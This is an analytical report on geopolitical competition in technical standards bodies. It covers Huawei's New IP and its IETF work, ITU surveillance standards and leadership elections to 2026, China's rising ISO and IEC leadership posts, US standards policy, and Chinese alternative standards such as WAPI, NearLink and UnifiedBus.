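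That description is only partly right. IPv6+ is Huawei's name for a group of additions to IPv6, and the best known of them, segment routing, is an IETF standard. The sender writes into each packet a list of points the packet should pass through, so an operator can steer urgent traffic along a faster path. Engineers from Cisco, Huawei, Bell Canada and SoftBank helped write one of its core specifications, which the IETF published in February 2021. To that extent Huawei was building on the existing protocol, as the IETF had told it to do. The part of New IP that remained was the attempt to have the ITU endorse such a package and recommend it to governments.

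Concern about proposals like New IP has continued since the name fell out of use. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) still lists "alternative network models" among its priorities, and opposes any that would give the ITU centralised control over routing and addressing.

### Facial recognition

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked ITU documents, that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and surveillance in cities and vehicles. The draft on facial recognition listed uses such as police checks on people in public places, attendance records at work, and matching faces in a crowd against a database of suspects. It also covered storing personal features, including race and skin colour.

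ITU documents of this kind mostly set out what a system must be able to do and which components it needs, and don't include the recognition software. Their commercial value lies in procurement, because when a city copies the requirements into a tender, the companies that wrote them already comply. Critics also objected that engineers were settling privacy questions in a committee with few specialists in human rights or data protection.

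According to the *Financial Times*, developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. China was also supplying surveillance equipment to many of these countries, so a buyer might get both the cameras and the rules for them from the same source. This account does not identify a country that made a facial-recognition Recommendation compulsory, which would be stronger evidence than the general pattern.

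Decoupling had little to do with the proposals, since the ITU had already been adopting video surveillance standards for about ten years. American export controls may have made the proposals harder to respond to. The United States put Dahua on the Entity List in October 2019, and the first lasting exemption, in 2020, covered only Huawei. An American engineer who wanted to dispute a Dahua draft in a closed meeting therefore had reason to ask a lawyer first. There is no record of this deciding the content of a standard.

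### Why one vote per state produces blocs

Africa has almost no members in 3GPP, but its 54 states have more than a quarter of the votes at the ITU. Most of these states have no company with a stake in how routers handle packets, so their delegates have little technical reason to prefer one proposal to another. A ministry official may instead be thinking about a loan, a trade agreement, the country's next candidate for a UN post or a neighbour's goodwill, and loses little by offering a vote on a technical matter in return. An Ericsson engineer has less freedom to vote for a worse radio design as a favour to Sweden's foreign ministry, because the engineer answers to Ericsson.

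The ITU's procedures also encourage countries to act in regional groups. The Internet Society explains that most proposals to the plenipotentiary conference, the four-yearly meeting that decides the ITU's direction, come from individual states or as common proposals from regional organisations. Governments in a region therefore settle their differences beforehand and arrive with a joint position. The ITU also allocates seats on its governing council by region. Companies and non-profit organisations may attend the conference only as observers without a vote, so those with a commercial reason to oppose a regional position cannot vote against it.

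The clearest bloc vote came in 2012, seven years before the Huawei listing, when governments met in Dubai and revised the International Telecommunication Regulations, the treaty on telecoms services that cross borders. Many Western governments feared that new provisions on spam and network security, and a resolution on the internet, would give states a pretext for controlling content. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed, including China, Russia and many African and Arab states. The United States, Japan and most of Europe were among the 55 that did not.

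The two camps disagreed about the role of governments in the internet, and they still do. Their dispute overlaps with the rivalry between Washington and Beijing but is older and wider. It shows up mainly in treaties and resolutions, which a majority can adopt, and much less in technical standards, where a few determined opponents can block a proposal, as they did with New IP.

### The elections of 2014 to 2026

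Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had spent most of his career at the ITU, was its secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. In June 2021 China and Russia jointly declared that the ITU should have a greater role in internet governance and that both countries should be better represented in its leadership. Russia then nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei, to succeed Zhao. The United States nominated Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who ran the ITU's development bureau.

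Member states chose between them in Bucharest on 29 September 2022. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25.

| Election for secretary-general | Candidates | Votes for the winner | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Zhao (China) | 152 of 156 | 97% |
| 2018 | Zhao (China) | 176 of 178 | 99% |
| 2022 | Bogdan-Martin (United States), Ismailov (Russia) | 139 of 172 | 81% |
| 2026 | Bogdan-Martin (United States) | 164 of 173 | 95% |

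The 2022 vote is weak evidence of how governments would choose between an American and a Chinese candidate. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and Bogdan-Martin was a well-known insider whose bureau had worked with developing countries for years. The press presented the vote as a choice between an open internet and one under state control, but if governments had voted on that question alone, the result ought to have looked more like Dubai. Many states that had signed the 2012 treaty must have voted for the American. The ballot was secret, but even if China voted for Ismailov, at most 24 other states did the same.

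The ITU has not yet had a contest between Chinese and American candidates for secretary-general. Nobody stood against Zhao in 2014 or 2018, and Bogdan-Martin had no challenger when she sought a second term in Doha on 12 November 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Almost every government has been willing to vote for a Chinese secretary-general and then for an American one. Some other posts are harder to win. The election for her deputy went to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026).

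Russia tried again in Doha for two lesser positions. Diplomats thought it had a better chance than before, because some governments wanted to restore normal relations. "The UN system has Ukraine fatigue," one Western diplomat said in *Russia hopes to reduce its isolation by getting posts* (Farge, 2026). Russia lost both votes on 16 November.

Russia's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, which handles disputes over radio interference, received 58 votes, compared with 111 for Azerbaijan's candidate and 70 for Kazakhstan's, according to Reuters' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). In the election for the 48-member council, Russia received 72 votes, and the five seats for its region went to Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026).

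These totals can't be compared with the 25 votes of 2022, because a state choosing several members at once can vote for both Russia and its rivals. Both board seats went to former Soviet republics with close ties to Moscow, so a government could reject Russia there without siding with the West. China kept its seat on the council, as CRI's *La Cina rieletta nel Consiglio dell'Unione internazionale delle telecomunicazioni* (2026) announced the same day, so if there was a Chinese and Russian bloc, it was much more effective for China than for Russia.

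### What the 2026 conference decided

At the Doha conference, which ended on 27 November, governments agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of artificial intelligence, support the development of international AI standards, and help developing countries acquire the skills to benefit from AI. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists these among priorities that also include submarine cables, emergency communications and the use of radio around the Moon. The wording gives the ITU a reason to do more work on AI standards, but it doesn't specify which ones or give the ITU authority over other bodies' AI work.

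The internet was more contentious. The ITU already has standing resolutions on IP networks, domain names, the move to IPv6 and internet services that compete with telephone companies. Its secretary-general reports to the council on the work done under them, and the ITU published the latest report in March 2026. Some governments wanted to go further, with proposals on the ITU's part in IP-based networks, the security of domain names, internet identifiers and the fees that networks pay one another.

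The main dispute was over the treaty that had split the Dubai conference. On 7 November, two days before the meeting opened, a group of African countries submitted an amendment on how the ITU reviews the treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. An expert group had already finished one review. Some governments wanted to reopen negotiations, while others wanted to stop reviewing the treaty. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference because it feared a repeat of the 2012 conference in Dubai.

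The outcome of the dispute is not public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain what happened to the internet proposals, and that only authorised users can open the provisional Final Acts, the conference's binding record. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed. The other 21 may not have objected to anything, since some delegations leave early or lack the authority to sign. In Dubai, by contrast, many governments had announced that they would not sign.

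The United States remained an active member of the ITU throughout. Since the start of 2025 it had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization and announced that it would leave UNESCO. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 more international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments working on internet freedom, but not the ITU. The Associated Press reported that the administration wanted to focus on standard-setting UN agencies where it competed with China, such as the ITU. Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, calls Bogdan-Martin Washington's preferred candidate.

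Rivalry with China therefore seems to have kept the United States in the ITU while it was leaving other parts of the UN. Losing the Freedom Online Coalition may still weaken the United States there, because it has only one vote and has to find allies before meetings start.

### Who writes with whom in the IETF

If Chinese and Western engineers were working together less on internet protocols, the change should be visible in the IETF, where engineers publish specifications under their own names. Researchers can count the pairs of people who have written a document together and compare the share that are mixed, with one Chinese and one Western author, with the share expected by chance. Suppose 80 of 100 authors are Western and 20 are Chinese. Random pairing would make about 32% of the pairs mixed. A figure of 5% would mean that the two groups mostly worked apart, and a fall from 30% to 5% after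 2019 would suggest that something had caused them to work together less.

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) draws on the largest body of data of this kind, covering 2.4 million e-mails, 8,711 published documents and 4,512 authors. Over two decades the North American share of authors fell and the European and Asian shares grew. The membership widened gradually, and nearly all of the change came before the Huawei listing. The paper mainly examines why some protocols succeed, however, and its data end in 2020, too soon to show much effect from decoupling.

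Riccardo Nanni, who also worked on the surveillance studies with ten Oever, interviewed engineers for *The "China" question in mobile Internet standard-making* (2021). The interviews suggested that Chinese companies mostly pursued their own commercial interests, benefited from a single global internet and had little reason to break it up. Interviewees may leave out what they would rather not say, but his conclusion is consistent with Huawei's work at the time. Its engineers were writing segment routing specifications with Cisco, one of its main American competitors, while the Entity List was making conversations in other committees difficult.

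The IETF's public drafts and mailing lists made this easier, because an American engineer could reply to a Huawei proposal there without a licence.

Chinese participants behave in the IETF much as newcomers from other countries have done. They attend in large numbers, submit many drafts and look for co-authors at established companies, but they still hold a smaller share of the leadership than of the attendance. Proposals there also have to win over people who run networks, and Huawei's allies at the ITU could not help with that.

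### State control or an open door

Critics see the ITU proposals as an effort to bring the internet under government control. They can point to the ministry's name on New IP, China's signature on the 2012 treaty and its joint statement with Russia. Beijing has long argued that each state should govern the internet on its own territory, and a network designed by a UN agency, with identification built into every packet, would suit that policy. A company that only wanted faster delivery for factory robots could have gone to the IETF group that was already working on it.

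Others think China turned to the ITU because it was easier for a newcomer to take part there. Americans and Europeans had run the IETF for decades, and it works in English through long e-mail arguments. At the ITU, a Chinese delegation had equal standing from its first day, interpreters, and a secretary-general from its own country. Bonuses paid in China for submitting proposals may also explain some of the proposals. Futurewei's engineers published New IP at academic conferences and invited criticism, which would be an unlikely way to introduce a censorship system covertly.

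The companies and the ministry probably wanted different things from the same document. Commercial motives explain most of the engineering and why Huawei went on to pursue similar functions inside the IETF. The ministry's interest is the more likely reason that anyone asked an organisation of governments to redesign the internet from the top down. The African amendment on the telecoms treaty complicates this, because it came from governments with their own grievances about an internet whose rules they had little part in writing. Some of them would want a larger role for the ITU even if China had never proposed anything.

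## China's growing role in ISO and IEC committees

Since the late 1990s, China has taken on many more ISO and IEC secretariats, which run the committees, and convenorships of the working groups where experts write the text. Over the same period, the number of American secretariats has fallen in ISO and stayed flat in IEC. Most of these posts go to national bodies that offer to do the work, whereas the ITU elects its leaders every four years.

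### What the counts show

The United States Studies Centre compiled the fullest set of figures, using annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data. Its ISO count combines secretariats and convenorships. By this count, China held 21 leadership posts in 1998 and 373 in 2023, about three times its 2012 total. China overtook Japan, France and Britain between 2019 and 2022 and ranked third in 2023.

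For IEC, the centre counts only secretariats. China had six in 2012 and 15 in 2024, far behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27. China participates in many more committees than it leads. In 2024 it took part in 763 ISO committees, more than any of the major Western powers, and in 195 of IEC's 216.

Rühlig (2023), in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, gives the position in May 2023:

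| Country | ISO secretariats | IEC secretariats | ISO committees joined | IEC committees joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 131 | 38 | 706 | 190 |
| United States | 92 | 27 | 554 | 171 |
| Japan | 81 | 23 | 648 | 185 |
| France | 80 | 22 | 634 | 169 |
| China | 78 | 14 | 746 | 191 |
| Britain | 75 | 19 | 704 | 172 |

A decade earlier, the United States had held 119 ISO secretariats. It already held 27 IEC secretariats in November 2021, according to *Participation in ISO*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

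China's rise and the Western decline both began before decoupling. The French standards body AFNOR (2015) reported that China's responsibilities were growing very fast and that this growth, along with Japan's, was reducing the relative weight of every European body except Germany's. The United States Studies Centre dates the clearest Western decline in ISO from around 2015. China overtook three countries after 2019, but it had been gaining on them for years.

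### A pause in secretariats, growth in working groups

Sheehan and Feldgoise looked at secretariats alone and found that China's leadership had levelled off. It held 69 ISO secretariats in 2021, slightly fewer than in 2016, and ranked sixth. SESEC's count rose from six in 2000 to 79 in 2019, fell to 66 in 2020 and rose to 68 in 2021. By May 2023 China held 78, about as many as in 2019.

This is consistent with the figure of 373 posts. If 78 of them were secretariats, about 295 were convenorships, and their number could grow while the number of secretariats hardly changed. The loss of 13 secretariats in 2020 has no documented cause. It came a year after the Huawei listing, but the listing did not stop Chinese institutes from running committees, and a change in how secretariats were counted could also explain the drop.

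China's rise in ISO seems to have resumed. China came fourth in AFNOR's 2019 ranking of countries by their responsibilities in ISO, according to EUROGIP's *France is one of the most active countries in standardization*, and third in the 2024 edition, according to AFNOR's *France-China* (2025). *Deutschland bleibt weltweit führend beim Engagement in der internationalen Normung*, from the German standards body DIN, reports that Germany leads with 17.1% of ISO secretariats and that China has doubled its share.

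### What the totals leave out

All ISO members except Britain chose the number of secretariats as the main measure of their influence, according to EUROGIP's *International standardization barometer 2015*. A draft plan for 2026 from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, *知的財産推進計画２０２６・国際標準部分抜粋（案）*, sets a target for Japan to stay in the top five until 2030.

But a score of this kind gives a committee on karst, the landscape that forms when water dissolves limestone, the same weight as one on medical equipment. China runs the karst committee. By Rühlig's figures, China held 24.1% of ISO's secretariats for metallic materials but only 0.8% of those for health, the environment and medical equipment, where Germany held 26.1%. In November 2021, China belonged to all 100 ISO committees that SESEC classed as related to digital technology and ran seven of them, while the United States ran 24.

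China has often gained posts in new fields, where no other country is already in charge. Between 2015 and 2020 it obtained ISO secretariats for rare earths, foundry machinery and online transactions. In 2022 it won five of nine new secretariats. One of these, for brain-computer interfaces, was its first subcommittee secretariat in JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology.

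The totals also don't show how many people each country sends. China might have one delegate in a committee where Germany has five. And the totals count countries, although companies pay most of the experts. The United States Studies Centre gives the example of an American company whose experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could each represent a different country. A count by country would miss the company's influence.

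The centre plotted each country's posts against its patents in force and its output of scientific papers to judge whether China has more posts than its technology warrants. Countries with more patents generally had more posts. China, Japan, South Korea and the United States had fewer posts than their patents would predict, and Germany had many more. Chinese subsidies may inflate the number of patents and papers, so China may be less under-represented than it looks. The comparison also can't show that innovation leads to posts, because a rich country can afford both.

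### What a secretariat can and cannot do

Convenors gain most of their advantage early, when they lead the group through the first drafts. Sheehan and Feldgoise observe that people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the finished standard. A secretariat also gains influence by nominating the committee's chair.

Rühlig cites the best available figure for the effect of these posts: in 2019 and 2020, half the standards from working groups under Chinese leadership had Chinese backing, compared with about a quarter overall. The posts may have contributed to this gap, but China also seeks posts in fields where it already has proposals, and a country that proposes a standard has good reason to offer someone to lead the work. A better test would compare the output of committees before and after their leadership passed to China for unrelated reasons, such as another country running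 out of money.

China needs other countries to produce a standard, even in a committee where it holds the secretariat. Work on a proposal cannot start until other countries agree to supply experts. In a committee with 16 or fewer participating members, at least four members must agree to do so. The draft must then pass ballots in which China has one vote.

In June 2026 the foundry machinery committee, whose secretariat China had obtained, asked for an exception to this rule for a safety standard on low-pressure die-casting machines. The main manufacturers are in China, Germany, Italy and Japan, and only a few of these countries had committed experts. ISO's Technical Management Board refused, according to Ohde (2026), in *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*. The board has 15 national bodies as members, including those of China and the United States. Mariko Ohde, an official at Japan's economy ministry,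 is Japan's member.

At the same meeting, China asked for a new committee on business clusters, meaning groups of related companies and institutions in one area. Board members objected that existing committees already covered the subject. The board declined to create the committee and proposed giving the work to the innovation management committee, after consulting all ISO members. It treated an Iranian proposal on construction management the same way.

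However, the board let all members vote on a South Korean proposal on groundwater. It did the same for a joint proposal on responsible business from Britain, Brazil, France, Denmark and India, although members had complained of overlap in that case too. Four decisions are too few to tell whether politics played a part, but they do show that China, which holds one of the board's 15 seats, cannot create a committee just by proposing one.

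### Looking for a bloc in the ballots

Chinese companies share one national vote in ISO and IEC, but each has its own in 3GPP. Rühlig therefore thinks national coordination works better in bodies that do not give each country one vote. A voting bloc in ISO would have to consist of countries rather than companies.

There is no public evidence that other countries have voted with China on an ISO or IEC ballot for political reasons, and neither Rühlig nor Sheehan and Feldgoise identify a case. Rühlig's example of coordinated voting is the 3GPP meeting in Reno, and he quotes a Chinese academic who attributed the Chinese companies' support for Huawei there to nationalism. Sheehan and Feldgoise mention a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report of two telecoms meetings at which Chinese participants were told to vote for Huawei's proposal. They think such cases are exceptions and tend to occur in bodies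 whose members are governments, such as the ITU.

The lack of evidence means less here than it would in 3GPP, because ISO and IEC do not publish how each country voted. Even Ohde's detailed account of the board reports only that, in several postal votes, most members approved and opinions were divided. The United States Studies Centre wants both organisations to publish votes and proposals, partly so that researchers can study influence properly.

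Votes would be hard to interpret even if they were published. A country that has bought Chinese trains has a commercial reason to support a Chinese railway standard, whatever its government thinks of Beijing. Its national standards body also decides its position in a domestic committee where local companies, which may include subsidiaries of foreign ones, debate it. Chinese companies with a legal presence in Europe, for example, can join the national bodies there.

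A researcher would need to compare how often pairs of countries voted alike before and after a political event, such as a large loan, in committees where the smaller country had no industry to protect. Iran might be a useful case because it has joined 149 more ISO committees since 2017, a rise that the centre cannot explain.

### Beijing's strategy and payments

Until 2018, Chinese standards came almost entirely from state institutions. A law that took effect that year let industry associations write their own standards and encouraged companies to declare theirs. But ministries still oversee the national standards, and Rühlig reports that officials informally encourage associations to work on particular subjects. Private Chinese companies employ fewer than 28% of China's registered standards experts, state-owned companies about 25%, and research institutions and universities 23%.

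Officials also launched a research project in 2018, China Standards 2035, whose recommendations set off intense infighting in the bureaucracy. The resulting strategy, the National Standardization Outline of October 2021, gives international standards the same weight as domestic ones. It calls for closer cooperation with countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects.

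The Outline left out the research project's proposal for a standards forum that would have helped Belt and Road countries coordinate before ISO and IEC meetings. Beijing did not adopt the proposal, which is the closest thing in China's published plans to an organised voting bloc.

Chinese local governments pay for contributions to international standards. In March 2022, Chaoyang District in Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan, and Rühlig found offers of as much as a million yuan elsewhere. Paying by the number of contributions encourages companies to split one proposal into several, although the schemes cap how much anyone can claim.

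The central government also decides which institutions may seek posts. In April 2026 the market regulator provisionally approved three rival bidders for the secretariat of IEC's avionics committee, according to SESEC's *SAMR Announces Preliminary Approvals for Chinese Institutions Seeking Key IEC Roles* (2026). Two belong to the state aircraft makers AVIC and COMAC, and the third is a certification company in Guangzhou. Chinese institutions thus compete with each other before one of them represents the country at IEC.

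China's output of proposals and standards has risen quickly. Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, reports the regulator's figures for 2025. China submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC, 16% more than in 2024, and led the development of 285 published standards. It led 1,183 in the five years to 2025, 88% more than in the previous five. These official totals count minor and major standards equally.

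China also promotes its own standards directly. By September 2019 it had signed 90 cooperation agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions. In November 2025 officials claimed that China and other countries mutually recognized more than 500 standards, according to SESEC. By the end of 2025 China had published 2,779 of its national standards in foreign languages.

Such agreements may have little effect. Chinese experts concede that many are vague, and Sheehan and Feldgoise call the Belt and Road memorandums largely ceremonial. Construction contracts have more effect, because Chinese lenders and builders have required Chinese standards for railways in Indonesia, Nigeria, Laos and elsewhere, and a country that adopts those standards may need Chinese suppliers for decades.

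China adopts fewer international standards at home than its role in writing them would suggest. The Outline sets a target for 85% of Chinese standards to match international ones. Rühlig cites an estimate that the share fell from 69% in 1998 to 21% in 2017. He suggests that Chinese institutes prefer to write their own standards because that creates more work for them. If so, the target may be a way for Beijing to overcome their resistance.

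### The American system

The United States leaves standards work largely to private organisations. Its national body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), says the country holds more than 100 ISO or joint ISO/IEC secretariats. ANSI delegates most of them to American organisations with expertise in the field, and each industry decides which committees are worth funding.

ANSI also accredits almost 300 American standards organisations. Many of these regard themselves as international because they have foreign companies as members, and they do not accept that ISO and IEC take priority. Some American engineers therefore write internationally used standards that are not counted in ISO's figures, and a fall in the number of American secretariats does not necessarily mean an equal fall in American influence.

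The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 requires the US Commerce Department to monitor how well international standards bodies represent American interests. The department's standards agency, NIST, published its first review in 1988. NIST received $1.24 billion in 2023 for research and promoting American standards work. Europe has no equivalent, and Rühlig notes that in this respect the American system is more state-led than the European one.

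In 2023 the Biden administration published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies. It aims to increase public and private participation while preserving what it calls "good-faith engagement on the technical merits". An implementation plan in July 2024 promised incentives to take part. Cost is an obstacle for small companies, since sending one engineer to committees can cost more than $300,000 a year. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act created a pilot programme to help, but the programme still had no funding when Sheehan and Feldgoise wrote in February 2023.

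Since 2025, American changes have mainly concerned speed and organisation. ANSI set up a council in 2025 to link industry consortia and open-source projects with formal standards bodies, and a NIST pilot prepares draft standards on artificial intelligence before a committee takes them up, to shorten the search for consensus (ANSI 2026). Neither subsidises seats in ISO or IEC. In Germany, DIN's coordination office is worried about the pace of Chinese work and wants to examine with the federal government how to finance international secretariats, which would be closer to such a subsidy.

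Americans have not withdrawn from the committees. In November 2025 they attended a JTC 1 meeting in Chengdu that had more than 100 delegates, 29 of them from China, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

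### Whether Washington misreads the bodies

Sheehan and Feldgoise think Washington has misunderstood how standards bodies work and underrates the protection that consensus and voluntary adoption provide. American standards professionals told them that Chinese participants normally follow the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise therefore see more danger in an American overreaction, such as cutting public funding or banning Chinese participants, than in China's current conduct, though they call their view of that conduct tentative.

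Rühlig pays more attention to the party-state's role behind China's delegates. Western companies also build up expertise, seek leadership posts and coordinate their positions, but in China the party-state funds and steers each of these activities, which ties technical work to political aims. He sees risks to security, to human rights and to countries that become dependent on one supplier.

Rühlig differs most from Sheehan and Feldgoise over the Belt and Road. He considers the spread of Chinese standards through construction projects "by far the most concerning development", but acknowledges that nobody keeps a register of them. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases apart from railways. Without a survey of contracts, it is hard to say whether the problem is rare or only poorly recorded.

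On ISO and IEC themselves, the evidence favours Sheehan and Feldgoise. A study that Congress ordered in 2021, cited by the United States Studies Centre, found in 2022 that American companies considered both organisations robust and that Chinese-backed participants had gained little effective influence. The board's refusals in June 2026 support the same conclusion. But China can gain influence without breaking any rules, by paying people to write drafts that nobody else has the staff to write. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that this is a problem and, like Rühlig, want the United States to respond by participating more.

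Both also warn against shutting China out. Rühlig expects Beijing would then build rival institutions, and the 2021 Outline already called for China-based consortia that would attract foreign companies. The first such consortium opened in Shenzhen in September 2022.

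## Separate Chinese standards: WAPI, NearLink and chip connections

China was writing its own standards long before it planned consortia to attract foreign companies. They include TD-SCDMA, a third-generation mobile system; WAPI, a Wi-Fi security standard from 2003; NearLink, a rival to Bluetooth developed after 2019; and, more recently, several specifications for connecting chips. A separate standard may be unrelated to decoupling and may not harm the shared one. It therefore matters whether export controls caused each standard, whether anyone uses it outside China, and whether it replaces the shared standard or exists alongside it.

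### WAPI

A Wi-Fi network needs a way to check who is joining and to encrypt what they send. The method in the original IEEE standard was easy to break, and in 2003 China issued its own, called WAPI. When a laptop asks to join a WAPI network, a server that the laptop and the access point both trust checks the two devices. They then exchange random numbers and calculate the same encryption keys from these numbers, their addresses and a secret they already share. An eavesdropper can see the random numbers but can't calculate the keys without the secret.

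The IEEE was fixing its own security method at the same time, in an amendment called 802.11i. The amended method is similar to WAPI but uses different messages and normally a different cipher, so a device that supports only one method cannot join a network that uses only the other.

From 1 December 2003, China required WAPI in every Wi-Fi chip or system imported or made there for domestic use, as eWeek's *Chinas Wi-Fi Security Stance Ruffling Feathers* (2003) reported. Beijing had disclosed the details to only 11 Chinese companies. Foreign manufacturers had to license the technology through a Chinese one or stay out of the market, and manufacturers feared that the rule would fracture the trade in wireless equipment, according to CIO Australia. Intel and Broadcom said they would not develop WAPI products, according to eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004).

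American trade officials took up the complaint. In April 2004, six weeks before the compliance deadline, China promised to suspend the requirement indefinitely, revise the standard in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and take part in international standards bodies' work on the subject. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published these commitments.

China then took WAPI to ISO. In 2005, after ISO had moved the proposal to a slower procedure, the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, and accused ISO of favouring 802.11i. Both proposals later went to a five-month fast-track ballot that ended in March 2006. WAPI won the support of 22% of members and 802.11i won 86%, according to documents reported by InformationWeek. Some members objected that China had developed WAPI largely in private, had not disclosed some of its algorithms and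 had apparently made it incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reported that the Chinese group behind the standard blamed a "conspiracy" led by Intel and the IEEE.

China tried again with a more modest request. *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), by China's national body, argued for including WAPI as an option within the ISO standard, and in 2009 China proposed it as an "alternative security mechanism". South Korea, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Kenya voted with China to start work. This is a rare case in which the countries that sided with China are known, though their reasons are not. The Czech and Kenyan bodies took no further part. IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Wi-Fi, replied that China had not shown serious loopholes in the current standards, and China withdrew the proposal in 2011.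 It kept raising security objections to IEEE standards in ISO ballots, and a letter from IEEE 802 (2017) invited China's delegates to a meeting to resolve them.

WAPI survived in China as an addition to Wi-Fi. From 2009, regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple and Dell complied, but few people used WAPI. The WAPI industry alliance's 2025 guide for manufacturers, which Qualcomm's Chinese subsidiary helped to draft, explains how to combine WAPI security with the radio of Wi-Fi 7, the latest IEEE version. The China Electrotechnical Society's draft on power-grid networks covers networks that use IEEE 802.11 alone or with WAPI.

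China's WAPI mandate came more than fifteen years before the US put Huawei on its Entity List, so export controls can't have caused it. ISO's refusal to adopt WAPI left it with no real market abroad, and inside China it runs on the same Wi-Fi radio used elsewhere.

### NearLink

The case for blaming decoupling is much stronger with NearLink, a short-range wireless system also known as SparkLink. All About Industries traces it to the Entity List and to Huawei's temporary loss of access to the bodies that write the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth standards. The dates fit this explanation, as Huawei began development in 2019 and the alliance it leads was founded in September 2020. It published version 1.0 in November 2022 and registered as an international organisation in June 2023, according to ABI Research's *As the Short-Range Wireless Evolution Continues*.

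The industry alliances restored Huawei's membership within days in 2019, so it did not need a substitute for their standards to keep selling phones. The suspensions probably showed Huawei that it could lose access again. Huawei also had an ordinary commercial reason to want its own system, because it makes the phones, earphones and tablets that would use it. NearLink's error correction also relies on polar codes, which Huawei promoted for 5G. Export controls probably explain when work on NearLink began better than they explain why it has continued.

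NearLink has two modes:

- **SparkLink Low Energy** competes with Bluetooth in earphones, mice and car keys. It reportedly reaches 12 megabits per second, six times the rate of low-energy Bluetooth, with a delay of 250 microseconds.
- **SparkLink Basic** competes with Wi-Fi for video and large files. It reportedly reaches 1.2 gigabits per second with a delay of about 20 microseconds. The newest versions of Wi-Fi have a much higher peak rate, so its main attraction is the short delay.

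NearLink's extra speed matters for music. Uncompressed CD sound needs about 1.4 megabits per second, which nearly fills a 2-megabit Bluetooth link once control data is added, but uses about an eighth of NearLink's capacity. NearLink keeps delays short by dividing transmissions into very short frames, so a device with urgent data waits less for its turn. The short delays would suit factory machinery as well as games.

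By September 2023 the NearLink alliance had more than 300 members, including car manufacturers, chipmakers and research institutes. Almost all are Chinese, according to TechSpot. About 100 million NearLink devices had shipped by 2026, compared with a few billion Bluetooth devices every year, TechSpot reported. NearLink is spreading within Huawei's own range, however. In June 2026 the company put it in all four models of its nova 16 series, which starts at 2,699 yuan, according to GizChina's *Huawei's nova 16 Series Pushes NearLink Into the Mainstream* (2026).

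These phones still have Bluetooth. Huawei's support page lists NearLink as an additional feature of selected phones, with its own switch in the settings. Some of the modules that manufacturers build into products combine Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and NearLink. A phone without Bluetooth could not connect to most of the headphones, watches and cars that people already own.

NearLink has barely reached foreign markets or phone brands other than Huawei. In November 2026 the alliance's secretary-general, Guosong Zeng, was still seeking support from the chipmakers MediaTek, STMicroelectronics and NXP. DIGITIMES's *NearLink looks to chip vendors to expand beyond Huawei ecosystem* (2026) describes their support as critical to adoption by other phone makers. In June 2026, Huawei promised to release the code for the whole protocol as open source on 15 July, according to ITBear's *华为龚体：星闪协议栈7月15日全量开源* (2026).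 That would make NearLink cheaper to try, but a phone maker would still need a chip that supports it.

YanLink, a company headquartered in Paris, has brought NearLink to an open-source project run by the Eclipse Foundation. But the Eclipse Foundation's *Welcoming YanLink* identifies the company's leader, Yang Liu, as the executive director of the SparkLink alliance, so this is the alliance promoting its own system abroad rather than independent European adoption.

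### Links between AI chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Suppose each chip calculates for 8 milliseconds and then exchanges results for 2, so it spends 80% of its time calculating. A company whose chips are half as fast needs twice as many to do the same work. If the exchange among twice as many chips takes 4 milliseconds, each chip spends only 67% of its time calculating. A company with slower chips therefore gains a great deal from faster links between them.

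Huawei is in this position because American rules have restricted its access to the most advanced foreign factories since 2020. Its solution is UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese. In 2025 Huawei presented the design as a single replacement for the links inside a computer, the links between AI chips, and TCP/IP within a data centre (Tom's Hardware, 2025). It opened the specification to other companies that September, according to CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit* (2025). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* (2025) gives the intended scale as more than 10,000 chips in one unit and eventually a million in a cluster. A revised version, 2.0.1, released on 30 May 2026, supports more types of hardware and adds instructions for firmware and operating systems, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download Included)*.

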